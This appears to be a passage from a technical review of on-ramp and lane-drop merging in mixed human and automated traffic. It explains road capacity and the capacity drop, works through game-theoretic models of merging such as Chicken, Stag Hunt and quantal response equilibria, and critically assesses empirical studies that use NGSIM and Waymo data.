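# Lane merging in mixed human and automated traffic: game-theoretic equilibria and the evidence for coordination

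## What happens at a merge, and the ideas needed to analyse it

At a merge, two streams of traffic travelling in the same direction become one. The most familiar kind on a motorway is the on-ramp, where vehicles from a slip road join others already at speed, and jams often start there. Traffic engineers have long studied merging as a problem of road capacity. It is now also a problem about decisions, because software drives some of the vehicles and its designers must choose how readily those vehicles give way. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe both the capacity and the decisions.

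### The manoeuvre

A motorway ramp often ends in an acceleration lane, an extra strip beside the motorway where joining vehicles pick up speed. At 90 km/h, a vehicle reaches the end of a 250-metre acceleration lane in ten seconds, and it must join the motorway before then. In the first second or two, the driver of the merging vehicle (the one leaving the ramp) looks for a gap in the lane alongside, measured bumper to bumper between two vehicles. The vehicle just behind that gap is the mainline vehicle. Its driver can brake to widen the gap, hold speed and leave the merging vehicle to squeeze in or drop back, or move over into the next lane. The merging driver can speed up, slow down or go now. Each driver's best action depends on what the other does, so each has to guess. They reach the same spot at the same time if both press on, and they both lose time and leave the gap unused if both brake.

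Klitzke, Gimm and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction and Analysis of Highway On-Ramp Merging Scenarios from Naturalistic Trajectory Data*, used cameras on masts to track 144 vehicles joining the A39 motorway near Braunschweig in Germany. Their software recognised 137 of the merges. Half of those drivers began to move across within the first 27% of the acceleration lane, and about 80% within the first half. Ten were still crossing when the lane ended. The seven merges that the software missed also finished well past the end of the lane, so about 12% of all the vehicles (17 of 144) finished merging after the lane ended.

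The drivers who entered between two mainline vehicles had plenty of room. The time to the vehicle in front plus the time to the vehicle behind averaged 9.7 seconds and was never less than 5. Gaps that long exist only in fairly light traffic. In a full lane, vehicles follow about two seconds apart, so somebody has to make room for a merging vehicle.

Mainline drivers rarely change lanes to make room for a merging vehicle. In *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024) used roadside laser scans of American ramps and a German set of recorded trajectories to identify 4,113 mainline vehicles that had spent more than five seconds within 60 metres of a merging vehicle. Only 135 of them, or 3.3%, changed lanes (2.3% in the American data, 7.8% in the German). The other 96.7% includes both drivers who braked and drivers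 who held their speed, so the figure doesn't show how often drivers yield. The low rate of lane changes does suggest that a model in which the mainline driver either yields or holds speed leaves out little.

*Understanding the merging behavior patterns and evolutionary mechanism at freeway on-ramps* (2021) notes that the decision point varies from merge to merge, and that in congestion a driver may have to keep deciding whether to go. A model that has each driver decide once, at a fixed point, leaves out both of these features.

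### Ramps, lane drops and weaving sections

At an on-ramp, only the merging vehicle has to move over by a certain point, and traffic rules generally give the mainline priority. At a lane drop, a lane of the main road ends and all its traffic must move over. Priority is less clear there, and some road authorities ask drivers to take turns. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (Anupriya, Graham and colleagues, 2021) examined a lane drop on State Route 24 in Oakland, California, where, between 2005 and 2010, afternoon westbound traffic had to merge from four lanes into two to enter a tunnel.

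A weaving section is an on-ramp closely followed by an off-ramp, so that joining and leaving vehicles must cross each other's paths. The Transportation Research Board's *Highway Capacity Manual* (2022), the standard American reference, describes the simplest form, in which one continuous extra lane connects the two ramps. Joining drivers must move out of that lane and departing drivers must move into it within the same few hundred metres, before the off-ramp. According to the manual, a longer section gives both groups more time and space to change lanes and generally raises capacity.

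### From headway to capacity

Headway is the time between successive vehicles passing the same point. A lane with an average headway of *h* seconds carries 3,600/*h* vehicles an hour, so a headway of 2 seconds gives 1,800.

That is a round figure, and roads in good conditions do better. *3.2.8 Validation*, guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation, lists 2,400 cars an hour per lane for an ordinary stretch of freeway with a free-flow speed of 70 or 75 mph, a headway of 1.5 seconds. Capacity is lower at merges. In *Evaluating the Effect of Geometry and Control on Freeway Merge Bottleneck Capacity*, Asgharzadeh (2019) analysed 17 American merge sites and estimated that, where no signal regulated the ramp, capacity was 2,048 cars an hour per lane on three-lane roads, 1,959 on four-lane roads and 1,745 on five-lane roads. Those flows correspond to headways of roughly 1.8 to 2.1 seconds.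 Capacity here means the flow at which the chance of a breakdown reaches 15%, so a merge can jam below it. The length of the acceleration lane made no significant difference.

When a lane is full, one driver's hesitation at a merge delays everyone behind. Suppose vehicles are travelling at 2-second headways, with 300 queuing to get through, and a mainline driver, unsure what the merging vehicle will do, drops back 2 seconds further than necessary. The merge loses room for one vehicle, and everyone behind arrives 2 seconds later. This adds up to ten minutes of delay across the queue, of which the driver who hesitated bears 2 seconds. In light traffic the same hesitation causes almost no delay, because the next driver catches up.

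### The capacity drop

Once a queue forms at a merge, the road usually carries less traffic than it did just before. *Capacity drop* (Yuan, Knoop and Hoogendoorn, 2015) defines this drop as the difference between the road's capacity and its queue discharge rate, which is the flow out of the front of a queue when nothing further down the road restricts it.

*On-Ramp Metering Experiments to Increase Freeway Merge Capacity* (Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad, 2005) uses video to document this at a merge in San Diego. At 6:16 on the morning of 21 October 2003, just after the number of vehicles in the lane nearest the ramp reached 16, the outflow fell from 9,600 to 8,700 vehicles an hour, a loss of nearly 10%. Drivers swerved into the other lanes to get round the slow traffic, which spread the queue across the whole road. On 11 August 2004 the outflow dropped by 11%, from 9,650 to 8,600, again just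 after the count passed 16.

On the 2003 morning, the researchers then used the ramp meter, a signal that releases vehicles from the ramp at a set rate, to cut the ramp flow from 740 vehicles an hour to 400 for short periods. Lane changing fell at once. By 6:33 the queue had cleared from the merge, and when they restored the old rate at 6:37, the outflow returned to 9,600. Four minutes later 16 vehicles had gathered again and the flow collapsed. Because the researchers changed the ramp flow themselves, this is better evidence about causes than counts taken before and after a jam, though it comes from a single merge and the recovery was short.

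Estimates of the drop vary a good deal. Yuan and colleagues took 12 measurements on two three-lane Dutch motorways and found discharge rates from 5,220 to 6,840 vehicles an hour. The rate fell by about 29 vehicles an hour for each km/h of speed lost in the jam. They put the largest drop at up to 25%, but the figure depends on the capacity used for comparison. The lowest rate is 24% below the highest they measured and 17% below 6,300 vehicles an hour, the official Dutch capacity for a three-lane road with 15% trucks. That lowest rate was for traffic leaving stop-and-go waves, which are jams that travel backwards along the road. Queues standing at a bottleneck discharged faster.

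At one merge site, Chung, Rudjanakanoknad and Cassidy observed capacity drops of 5% to 18% on different occasions (*Relation between traffic density and capacity drop at three freeway bottlenecks*, 2007, cited in Han, Liu and colleagues, *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, 2026). *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks* (2025) estimates a drop from 1,396 to 1,283 vehicles an hour, about 8%, near a merge on a Japanese expressway. A 10% drop is equivalent to lengthening the average headway from 2 seconds to 2.2.

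Han and colleagues trace the capacity drop to hesitation. In drone footage of two weaving sections in Nanjing, some drivers who had braked were slow to accelerate again, which left gaps ahead of them. Two vehicles in one platoon lagged 3.5 and 4.2 seconds beyond a normal reaction time. Lane changes and sharp braking often set off such delays, so merges produce them. The gaps do not simply add up, because a second hesitation further ahead slows everyone behind it and can shrink the gap an earlier one left. Han and colleagues treat hesitation as a temporary state that any driver may fall into. If they are right, part of the capacity drop comes from driving behaviour, and automated vehicles might behave differently.

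Not everyone accepts that the drop exists. The economists Anderson and Davis (2020) compared flows before and after queues formed at three Californian bottlenecks over several hundred days, and found no drop. Anupriya and colleagues reply that this study may have misdated the start of queues, because it used the moment when upstream speeds fell below 30 mph. The objection is fair, since misdating the onset would blur a change of 10%. The size of Anderson and Davis's sample still counts in their favour, because most engineering studies use only a few days of data. However, their sites were lane drops, and their result does not explain why outflow at the San Diego merge fell and recovered as the experimenters altered the ramp signal.

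### Who, or what, is driving

SAE International, a standards body, grades vehicles from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of traffic simulation, counts a vehicle as automated at Levels 4 and 5, where the system does all the driving and never needs to hand control back, and at Level 3 while the system is in control. An automated vehicle (AV) in this sense is one whose software makes the driving decisions, which excludes a car with only cruise control.

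A connected automated vehicle (CAV) also exchanges messages with other vehicles or with the road operator. At a merge, two CAVs can communicate whether one will yield, while an AV without a radio link has to infer from the mainline vehicle's movements whether its driver means to yield, much as a person does.

Mixed autonomy means that human-driven and automated vehicles share the road. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles that are automated or, in some studies, connected and automated (CAVs). Two vehicles can coordinate a merge by exchanging messages only if both have the equipment, so the share of such merges is smaller than the penetration rate. If vehicles are mixed at random, both vehicles are CAVs in 4% of merges at 20% penetration and in 25% at 50% penetration.

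### The vocabulary of games

*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes the on-ramp merge as a classic setting for a two-player game. A *player* is anyone whose choice affects the result, here the driver or software of the merging vehicle and of the mainline vehicle. A *payoff* is a number for how good a result is for one player. For example, a driver who merges without braking has a higher payoff than one who loses three seconds. Payoffs in driving models usually combine time, safety and comfort, and with two players a small table can list them all.

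A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. If *u*ᵢ is the payoff of player *i*, *s*ᵢ\* its choice in equilibrium and *s*₋ᵢ\* the choices of everyone else, the condition is

*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*) for every player *i* and every alternative *s*ᵢ.

If the mainline vehicle holds its speed and the merging vehicle moves in behind it, the two are in equilibrium when neither would do better by changing only its own action. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be fair or quick. For large numbers of drivers choosing between lanes, traffic engineers use a closely related concept, the Wardrop equilibrium.

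The *social optimum* is the set of choices with the lowest total cost over all vehicles. If letting one vehicle in delays the mainline stream by a total of three seconds and saves the ramp queue ten, then letting it in is the social optimum. *Pareto efficiency* is a weaker standard: an outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could help one player without hurting another. If two drivers both brake and leave the gap empty, the outcome is not Pareto efficient, because one of them could have gone ahead without making the other worse off. An outcome can be Pareto efficient and still far from the social optimum, as when a long ramp queue waits so that one mainline driver does not have to ease off the accelerator.

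The *price of anarchy* measures the inefficiency caused by self-interest. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the social optimum. If total delay is 120 minutes in the worst equilibrium and 100 minutes at the social optimum, the price of anarchy is 1.2. The ratio depends on whose costs are counted. A two-player game counts only the two players' costs unless the modeller adds those of the vehicles behind them, even if there are 300.

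### Independent, altruistic and coordinated policies

A policy is a rule that determines what a vehicle does based on what it observes. Under an independent policy, each vehicle decides alone and for its own benefit. Under an altruistic policy, it still decides alone but gives some weight to how its actions affect others. For example, one lane-change model that Holley and colleagues tested has a "politeness" parameter that scales how much the effect on neighbouring drivers counts. It usually ranges from 0 to 1, but they also allowed negative values to represent aggressive driving. A coordinated policy sets the actions of several vehicles jointly, by having them exchange messages, by directing them all from one controller, or by training their software together so that each learns to fit in with the others.

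A single vehicle can behave altruistically even when all the drivers around it are human, but a coordinated policy needs other coordinating vehicles nearby, and at low penetration rates there will seldom be any.

Researchers often use "cooperative" for both altruistic and coordinated driving. Lin and Tian reserve the word for vehicles that communicate or coordinate to optimise a shared outcome, and they class vehicles that act independently as non-cooperative. A considerate vehicle with no radio would therefore be non-cooperative in their scheme, though other researchers would call it cooperative. This ambiguity makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a finding that "cooperative" vehicles cut delay at a merge may mean that software should be a little more generous, which a manufacturer could arrange alone, or that vehicles of every make must carry compatible radios and follow a common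 plan.

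## The two-car merge as a game

The first game-theoretic model of merging was Kita's *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (1999). Most earlier studies covered only how mainline traffic affects the merging driver. Kita observed that mainline drivers often make room, so each driver affects the other, and modelled their interaction as a two-person, non-zero-sum, non-cooperative game. It is non-zero-sum because one driver's loss need not be the other's gain, as when both lose in a near-collision. It is non-cooperative because the drivers cannot make a binding agreement beforehand, so each picks the best action given a forecast of what the other will do.

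In this game, the merging driver can merge or stay in the acceleration lane, and the mainline driver can give way or not. In Kita's model, giving way means moving into the next lane, which Holley and colleagues found to be rare. In the later models described below, the mainline driver gives way by slowing down.

Kita's main payoff is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speeds. If a mainline vehicle is 20 metres behind a merging vehicle and travelling 5 metres a second faster, the time to collision is four seconds. The calculation also includes the time left before the acceleration lane runs out.

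Kita applied the model to videotaped merges. Video records positions, speeds and choices but not payoffs, so the analyst has to infer the payoffs. The usual method is to write each payoff as a formula with unknown weights, solve the game for trial weights, and adjust them until the predicted choices match those on the tape as closely as possible. In an earlier conference version, *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps* (Kita, 1997), the drivers play mixed strategies, meaning they take each action with some probability. This suits estimation because the game then predicts how often drivers merge or give way, which can be compared with how often they did so on the tape. Kita later published a joint estimation model of the same game with two co-authors (Kita, Tanimoto and Fukuyama, *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Merging-Giveway Interaction*, 2002).

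Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, object to two of Kita's assumptions. Kita assumes that drivers have perfect information, but real drivers rely on what they can see. Kita also assumes that vehicles hold constant speeds throughout the merge, when in practice they speed up and slow down.

### A worked example

The payoffs in this table are invented to make the game's structure easier to see. Each cell lists the merging driver's payoff first and the mainline driver's second, both in seconds, with losses shown as negative numbers.

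| | Mainline vehicle yields | Mainline vehicle keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging vehicle merges** | 0, −2 | −10, −10 |
| **Merging vehicle waits** | −4, −2 | −4, 0 |

The mainline driver loses 2 seconds by yielding, even if the merging driver then fails to use the gap. The merging driver loses 4 seconds by waiting for the next gap, whatever the mainline driver does. If the merging driver goes and the mainline driver does not yield, both brake hard and lose 10 seconds each.

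The 10 seconds represent danger as well as delay, so researchers who estimate payoffs need a way to add the two together. In *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, Ji and Levinson (2020) use a cost function that weights the expected cost of a crash by γ and the value of the time lost by 1 − γ. A driver with γ near 1 cares almost entirely about safety, and time matters more as γ falls toward 0.

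The table has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In the first, the merging driver merges and the mainline driver yields. The merging driver would lose 4 seconds instead of none by waiting, and the mainline driver would lose 10 instead of 2 by keeping speed, so neither wants to change. The total loss is 2 seconds, which is the social optimum. In the second, the merging driver waits and the mainline driver keeps speed. The merging driver would lose 10 seconds instead of 4 by merging, and the mainline driver would lose 2 instead of none by yielding. This equilibrium is just as stable, but the total loss is 4 seconds.

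The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between their two options. Suppose the mainline driver yields with probability *q*. The merging driver then loses 10(1 − *q*) seconds on average by merging and 4 by waiting, so the two are equal when *q* = 0.6. Suppose the merging driver goes with probability *p*. The mainline driver then loses 10*p* seconds on average by keeping speed and 2 by yielding, so these are equal when *p* = 0.2. The drivers conflict when the merging driver goes and the mainline driver does not yield, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. In 48% of cases the mainline driver yields and the merging driver waits anyway, leaving the gap unused. The expected loss is 4 seconds for the merging driver and 2 for the mainline driver, or 6 in total. The price of anarchy is 3 if the mixed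 equilibrium counts and 2 if only the pure ones do.

The mixed equilibrium could describe traffic even if no driver chooses at random. For example, a fifth of merging drivers might always go and three fifths of mainline drivers might always yield, with no one able to tell in advance which kind of driver is alongside.

The mixed equilibrium has some odd properties. If each driver lost 20 seconds in a conflict instead of 10, conflicts would fall from 8% of encounters to 2%, but the expected total loss would still be 6 seconds, because drivers would become more timid and leave more gaps unused. Each driver's behaviour also depends on the *other* driver's payoffs. If the mainline driver lost 4 seconds by yielding instead of 2, the mainline driver would yield just as often as before, and the merging driver would go twice as often. Real drivers probably do not respond like this, which is one reason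 to look for a different explanation of their unpredictability.

### How a rule selects an equilibrium

The payoffs in the table do not determine which equilibrium the drivers will play. If the merging driver expects the mainline driver to yield, and the mainline driver expects the merging driver to wait, both press on and lose 10 seconds each. If each expects the other to press on, the merging driver waits, the mainline driver yields, and they lose a combined 6 seconds.

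A right-of-way rule gives both drivers the same expectation about who goes first. Where the mainline has priority, the merging driver does best to wait, expecting the mainline driver to keep going, and the mainline driver does best to keep going, expecting the merging driver to wait. The rule doesn't change the payoffs, but once both drivers expect each other to follow it, they do so out of self-interest, without police enforcement.

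The zipper convention, under which vehicles from the two lanes take turns, works in the same way. The mainline vehicle yields when it is the merging vehicle's turn, and the merging vehicle waits otherwise. If the turns are equally frequent, the merging driver loses an average of 2 seconds and the mainline driver 1, for a total of 3. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which both players can see a signal that assigns each of them an action, and neither gains by ignoring it.

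A rule can therefore be stable without being the best one available. In this table, mainline priority causes twice as much delay as always letting the merging vehicle in, yet no driver has a reason to break it. The ranking would reverse if yielding delayed the mainline car by 5 seconds instead of 2.

A rule also works only if both drivers believe in the same one. Kita and Tanimoto (2000) modelled a roundabout where drivers may believe in different rules, in *ドライバーの交通ルール認識と危険回避行動の推移に関するモデル分析*, a Japanese study of drivers' understanding of traffic rules. An entering driver meets a circulating driver, and each is one of two types, which hold different beliefs about the rule. Neither knows the other's type, so this is a game of incomplete information. In the simulation, drivers use each encounter to revise their estimate of how common each type is and their own view of the rule, so conventions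 can form or decay as drivers gain experience.

An automated vehicle also has to plan without knowing what the other driver expects. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2025) presents a planner that chooses a gap by solving a game written as a payoff table. The surrounding drivers could settle on different equilibria, so it plans the vehicle's movements in branches that allow for more than one.

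### Chicken, Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma

Several well-known games describe conflicts between self-interest and mutual benefit, and they differ in the order of their payoffs. Each player can cooperate, which here means giving way, or defect, which means pressing on. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, *R*. If both defect, each gets the punishment, *P*. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation, *T*, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, *S*. Greed is a motive to defect if *T* is greater than *R*, because a player then does better by defecting against a cooperator. Fear is a motive to defect if *P* is greater than *S*, because a player then does worse by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too.

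| Game | Order of payoffs | Example, in seconds (*T*, *R*, *S*, *P*) | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | *T* > *R* > *S* > *P* | 0, −2, −5, −10 | One player gives way and the other does not |
| Stag Hunt | *R* > *T* > *P* > *S* | −2, 0, −5, −3 | Both give way, or both press on |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* | 0, −2, −5, −3 | Both press on |

Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The only motive for driving on is greed, since each driver would like the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. In a Stag Hunt, the only motive for not cooperating is fear. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each does best by joining in unless the other goes off after a hare. A Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. Pressing on is better for each player whatever the other does, so both press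 on, although both would be better off if both gave way.

Each game needs a different remedy. In Chicken, the players need to agree on who goes first, so a priority rule is enough. In a Stag Hunt, each player needs reassurance that the other will cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a priority rule does not work because each player still gains by breaking it. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a fine, or the prospect of meeting again will help.

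The merging table is a borderline game of Chicken. The merging driver's payoffs are *T* = 0, *R* = −4, *S* = −4 and *P* = −10, and the mainline driver's are 0, −2, −2 and −10. Both drivers have the motive of greed but not of fear, and the pure equilibria are those typical of Chicken. The strict definition, however, requires *R* to be greater than *S*. Here they are equal because a driver who waits or yields loses the same amount of time whatever the other does. If both drivers give way, they lose 6 seconds in total, more than in either pure equilibrium.

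The type of game can vary with traffic density. Tanimoto, Kukida and Hagishima (2014) simulated drivers who either always stay in their lane or change lanes to get ahead, and took average speed as the payoff. A Prisoner's Dilemma arose at moderate densities. That game involves whole groups of drivers, so two drivers at a particular gap can still be playing Chicken.

### Drivers who make mistakes

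The quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, drops the Nash equilibrium's assumption that every player responds perfectly to the others. Players make errors, and they make costly errors less often than cheap ones. Their beliefs about each other are still right on average. *EvoQRE* (2026), a paper on simulating traffic, uses the common logit form. For a game that the players face once, the probability that a player chooses action *a* is

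*p*(*a*) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over every action *b* open to that player, and *U*(*a*) is the expected payoff of *a* given how likely the other players are to take each of their own actions. The parameter λ measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows their choices approach a Nash equilibrium.

If the mainline driver in the table yields 90% of the time, the merging driver loses 1 second on average by merging and 4 seconds by waiting. Waiting is then an error of 3 seconds, and with λ = 1 per second the formula gives it a probability of about 5%. If the mainline driver yields 65% of the time, the merging driver loses 3.5 seconds on average by merging, so waiting is an error of only half a second and has a probability of about 38%.

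In equilibrium, both drivers' probabilities must satisfy the formula at once. At λ = 0 each driver acts at random and conflict follows in 25% of cases. At λ = 0.5 there is only one equilibrium, in which the merging driver goes 86% of the time, the mainline driver yields 96% of the time, and conflict occurs in about 3% of cases. This is close to the better of the pure equilibria, because the mainline driver has more to lose by guessing wrong. Against a merging driver who is equally likely to go or wait, the mainline driver loses 5 seconds on average by keeping speed and 2 by yielding. The mainline driver therefore leans towards yielding, and the merging driver, anticipating this, goes. At λ = 1 there is little enough noise for an equilibrium near "wait and keep" to reappear, so the model again has more than one equilibrium to choose between.

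Arbis and Dixit (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, fitted a quantal response equilibrium to merges on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. Their data come from the American government's Next Generation Simulation programme (NGSIM), which recorded the path of every vehicle on several stretches of road. In 45 minutes of traffic, merging vehicles passed a vehicle in the adjacent lane 735 times. Arbis and Dixit excluded cases where either vehicle was travelling below 10 km/h, which left 397 interactions. They took the moment of decision to be when the rear of the merging vehicle cleared the front of the mainline vehicle. They counted the mainline driver as giving way if the driver was slowing by at least 0.25 metres per second squared at that moment.

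The payoffs depend on speeds, the distance to the end of the lane, and the square of each vehicle's speed, which represents the energy of a crash. Each driver's expected payoff depends on the probability that the other will give way or merge. Arbis and Dixit therefore started with guesses for those probabilities, estimated the weights on the payoff terms, used the weights to compute new probabilities, and repeated the last two steps until the values converged.

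They then estimated the weights on 70% of the interactions and predicted the other 30%, repeating this ten times with different random splits. On average, the model predicted 44.67 merges among the 119 held-out interactions, compared with 45.30 observed, and 25.44 instances of giving way, compared with 23.00 observed. The standard deviation of the number of merges was 5.27 in both the model and the data.

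This test is less demanding than it looks, because a model of this type contains constants that pull its average prediction towards the average in the data, and a random split of one site's traffic has nearly the same average in both parts. Arbis and Dixit did not report how often the model predicted individual drivers correctly, and they did not fit a Nash equilibrium to the same data for comparison. In their summary of the sample, they also give the share of mainline drivers who gave way as 53.9%, but their counts are 23 out of 119, which is 19%. The traffic was slow, with mainline vehicles averaging 17 km/h and merging vehicles 31 km/h, so the merging drivers were passing a queue and pushing in near its front.

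The fitted payoffs suggest that merging drivers tended to merge late, while mainline drivers were more willing to give way early. Near the end of the lane, merging drivers were therefore more likely to merge than mainline drivers were to give way, and the table predicts conflict under these conditions.

Later researchers have kept the formula and refined λ. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) models drivers who turn across oncoming traffic. It learns from data a separate λ for each distance from the point where the paths cross, on the idea that a driver's sense of danger changes with distance and affects how carefully the driver chooses. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) applies the formula to cut-ins as a form of leader-follower play. Before acting, the driver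 who cuts in works out the probability that the other will yield.

### Deciding again every half second

A merge takes several seconds, and either driver can change their mind during that time. In Kang and Rakha's model, the drivers replay the game every half second from the moment the merging vehicle reaches the acceleration lane. The merging driver can change lanes now, wait for the mainline vehicle to pass, or overtake it and use the gap in front. The mainline driver can yield or block.

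The payoffs combine a safety term, based on time to collision and headway, with a term that pushes the merging driver to go and grows as the end of the lane gets closer. Drivers add up the payoffs from every round so far, weighting each round δ times as much as the one before it. Recent rounds therefore dominate when δ is 1.4, and the earliest rounds matter most when δ is 0.6. The sum is meant to keep drivers from changing their minds at every small fluctuation. This use of repetition is narrower than what game theorists usually mean by a repeated game, in which players can later reward or punish each other for what they do now.

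Kang and Rakha tested the model on 1,504 observations from the NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles on the morning of 15 June 2005. They used 685 to estimate the weights and 819 to check the predictions. The best repeated version, with δ = 1.4, predicted 86.94% of the choices correctly. A one-shot version with the same payoff formulas, in which drivers forget earlier rounds, predicted 88.03%, about nine more choices. Their earlier one-shot model predicted 75.82%, so the improvement came from the new payoff formulas and memory added nothing. The repeated model's accuracy was lowest, at 80.46%, when δ was 0.6 and the past counted most.

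Kang and Rakha acknowledge that the field data cannot show a benefit from repetition. They attribute this to the sample, in which some combinations of choices are much rarer than others because few mainline drivers openly compete with a merging vehicle. Their case for memory rests on simulated merges. In one, the merging vehicle travels at 75 km/h, 7.5 metres ahead of a mainline vehicle travelling at 90 km/h. Drivers without memory switch back and forth between decisions, while drivers with memory decide to wait and keep to that decision. This is a good reason to use memory in a traffic simulator, where vehicles that kept changing decisions would create false disturbances, but it is not evidence that human drivers decide this way.

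In the fitted game, speed and position determine who goes first in most encounters, and the drivers compete only within a narrow range of speed differences. For example, with mainline traffic at 80 km/h and the mainline vehicle 10 metres behind, the merging driver waits if they are at least 10 km/h slower. If they are no more than 7 km/h slower, they merge and the mainline driver yields. If the difference is between 7 and 10 km/h, the merging driver goes while the mainline driver blocks.

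Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues (2021), in *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation*, compared Kang and Rakha's game and two other merging games with a standard model in which the merging driver looks for a safe gap and gets no help. On a short three-lane stretch with a 40-metre acceleration lane and heavy traffic, the standard model carried 7,276 vehicles an hour, Kang and Rakha's game 8,657, and the other two games just over 10,000. However, all three games produced some crashes, unlike the standard model, and the games with the highest flows tended to be more dangerous. The highest flows are also implausible, because 10,000 vehicles an hour on three lanes is over 3,300 per lane, and a good American freeway carries about 2,400. Solernou and colleagues had to fill in some details missing from the original papers, such as how hard a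 vehicle accelerates after each decision, so their choices, as well as the games, may have contributed to the crashes.

### Estimating the payoffs from Waymo's recordings

The studies so far assume a form for the game and then fit it. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, tried to find out from driving data which game it is. Their data came from sensors on the cars of Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, which also track surrounding vehicles. The 20-second recordings come from six American cities and their surroundings. Chung and colleagues extracted 7,636 lane changes at average speeds below 25 metres a second, and treated each as a game between the lane changer and the follower, the vehicle just behind it in the new lane. No lane change involved two Waymo cars. Both drivers were human in 5,397 cases, a human driver moved in front of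 a Waymo car in 1,706, and a Waymo car moved in front of a human driver in 533.

The study used k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups cases with similar measurements, to decide which vehicles cooperated. It sorted the lane changers into two groups using ten measurements and labelled the gentler group cooperative. That group's lane changes took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 for the other group, crossed the line at 4.1 degrees rather than 6.3, and brought no gain in speed. The study sorted the followers using four measurements. The cooperative followers slowed by an average of 5 metres per second and braked at up to 3 metres per second squared, while the others sped up slightly. By these definitions, 69.0% of Waymo lane changers cooperated, compared with 57.9% of human ones, and 33.1% of Waymo followers cooperated, compared with 26.1% of human ones.

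They then fitted a quantal response equilibrium in which eleven measurements from before the lane change, such as speeds and gaps, determine each side's payoffs. They set the payoff for mutual defection to zero. The fit gave them a separate payoff table for every event. They counted a table as a social dilemma if *R* > *P*, *R* > *S*, 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and there was greed or fear.

About 4% of events were dilemmas for the lane changer and about 11% for the follower. Most were Stag Hunts or Prisoner's Dilemmas. Chicken was rare, with 4 cases among lane changers and 54 among followers. The lane changer and the follower both faced a dilemma of some kind in only 33 of the 7,636 events, and they never both faced Chicken.

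In test sets of 2,291 events, the fitted model predicted the totals well, with 1,342 cooperative lane changers against 1,347 observed and 633 cooperative followers against 631. It was much less accurate for single events. Based on the hit rates that Chung and colleagues report for each combination of choices, the model predicted the correct combination about 53% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common one.

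The apparent rarity of Chicken is weak evidence that the table of seconds lost is a poor guide to merging. Chung and colleagues describe their study as focused on methodology, because the Waymo data contain inaccuracies, and warn that the words "cooperative" and "defective" are open to interpretation. The clustering measures how hard a follower braked, not why, so a follower who slowed for a red light would count as cooperative, and one who had plenty of room and drove on would count as a defector. The most common combination, at 40% of events, was a cooperative lane changer with a defecting follower, and many of these may have been routine lane changes in which nobody needed to yield.

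The events are also the wrong ones for testing a merge. They include ordinary lane changes on city streets, which a driver can easily abandon, whereas a merging driver is running out of road. The data also exclude drivers who wanted to change lanes but gave up because the follower blocked them, so they contain no cases of "wait and keep", one of the two pure equilibria of the merging game. In effect, the study measures how sharply drivers change lanes but not whether they decide to do so.

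The merging table fails two of the four conditions, because *R* equals *S* for both drivers and 2*R* is less than *T* + *S* (−8 against −4 for the merging driver). An event with those payoffs would not count as a dilemma, even though the drivers would have good reason to compete for the gap. The 89% to 96% of events that Chung and colleagues class as free of dilemmas may therefore include some contests over who goes first.

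Driving data also probably cannot reveal whether *R* is greater than *P*. A driver's choices show how much better one action is than another, given what the other driver is likely to do, so they can reveal greed and fear, which compare a driver's own two actions. But if both of a lane changer's payoffs rose by 5 whenever the follower cooperated, the lane changer would behave exactly as before, because both actions gained equally, while *R* would be 5 higher relative to *P*. The dilemma counts depend on whether *R* exceeds *P*, so they partly reflect how the fitting procedure happened to set the payoff levels.

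Chung and colleagues then simulated how cooperation might spread. They placed 400 vehicles on a 20-by-20 grid. Each vehicle's strategy was to always cooperate or always defect, and 51% of the automated vehicles and 42% of the human drivers started as cooperators. At each step the computer drew one of the 7,636 payoff tables, and every vehicle played its neighbours, once as lane changer and once as follower. Each vehicle then compared its average payoff with that of a random neighbour of the same type. The better the neighbour had done, the more likely the vehicle was to copy its strategy.

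Cooperation rose over 200 steps at automated shares of 20%, 50% and 80%. With the widest neighbourhoods, all 20 runs ended in full cooperation. The share of cooperators was highest when half the vehicles were automated. Chung and colleagues attribute this to each type having enough of its own kind nearby to learn from. At a 20% share, the automated vehicles hardly changed unless the simulation also shuffled vehicles around the grid, so the rise in cooperation there came mostly from the human drivers.

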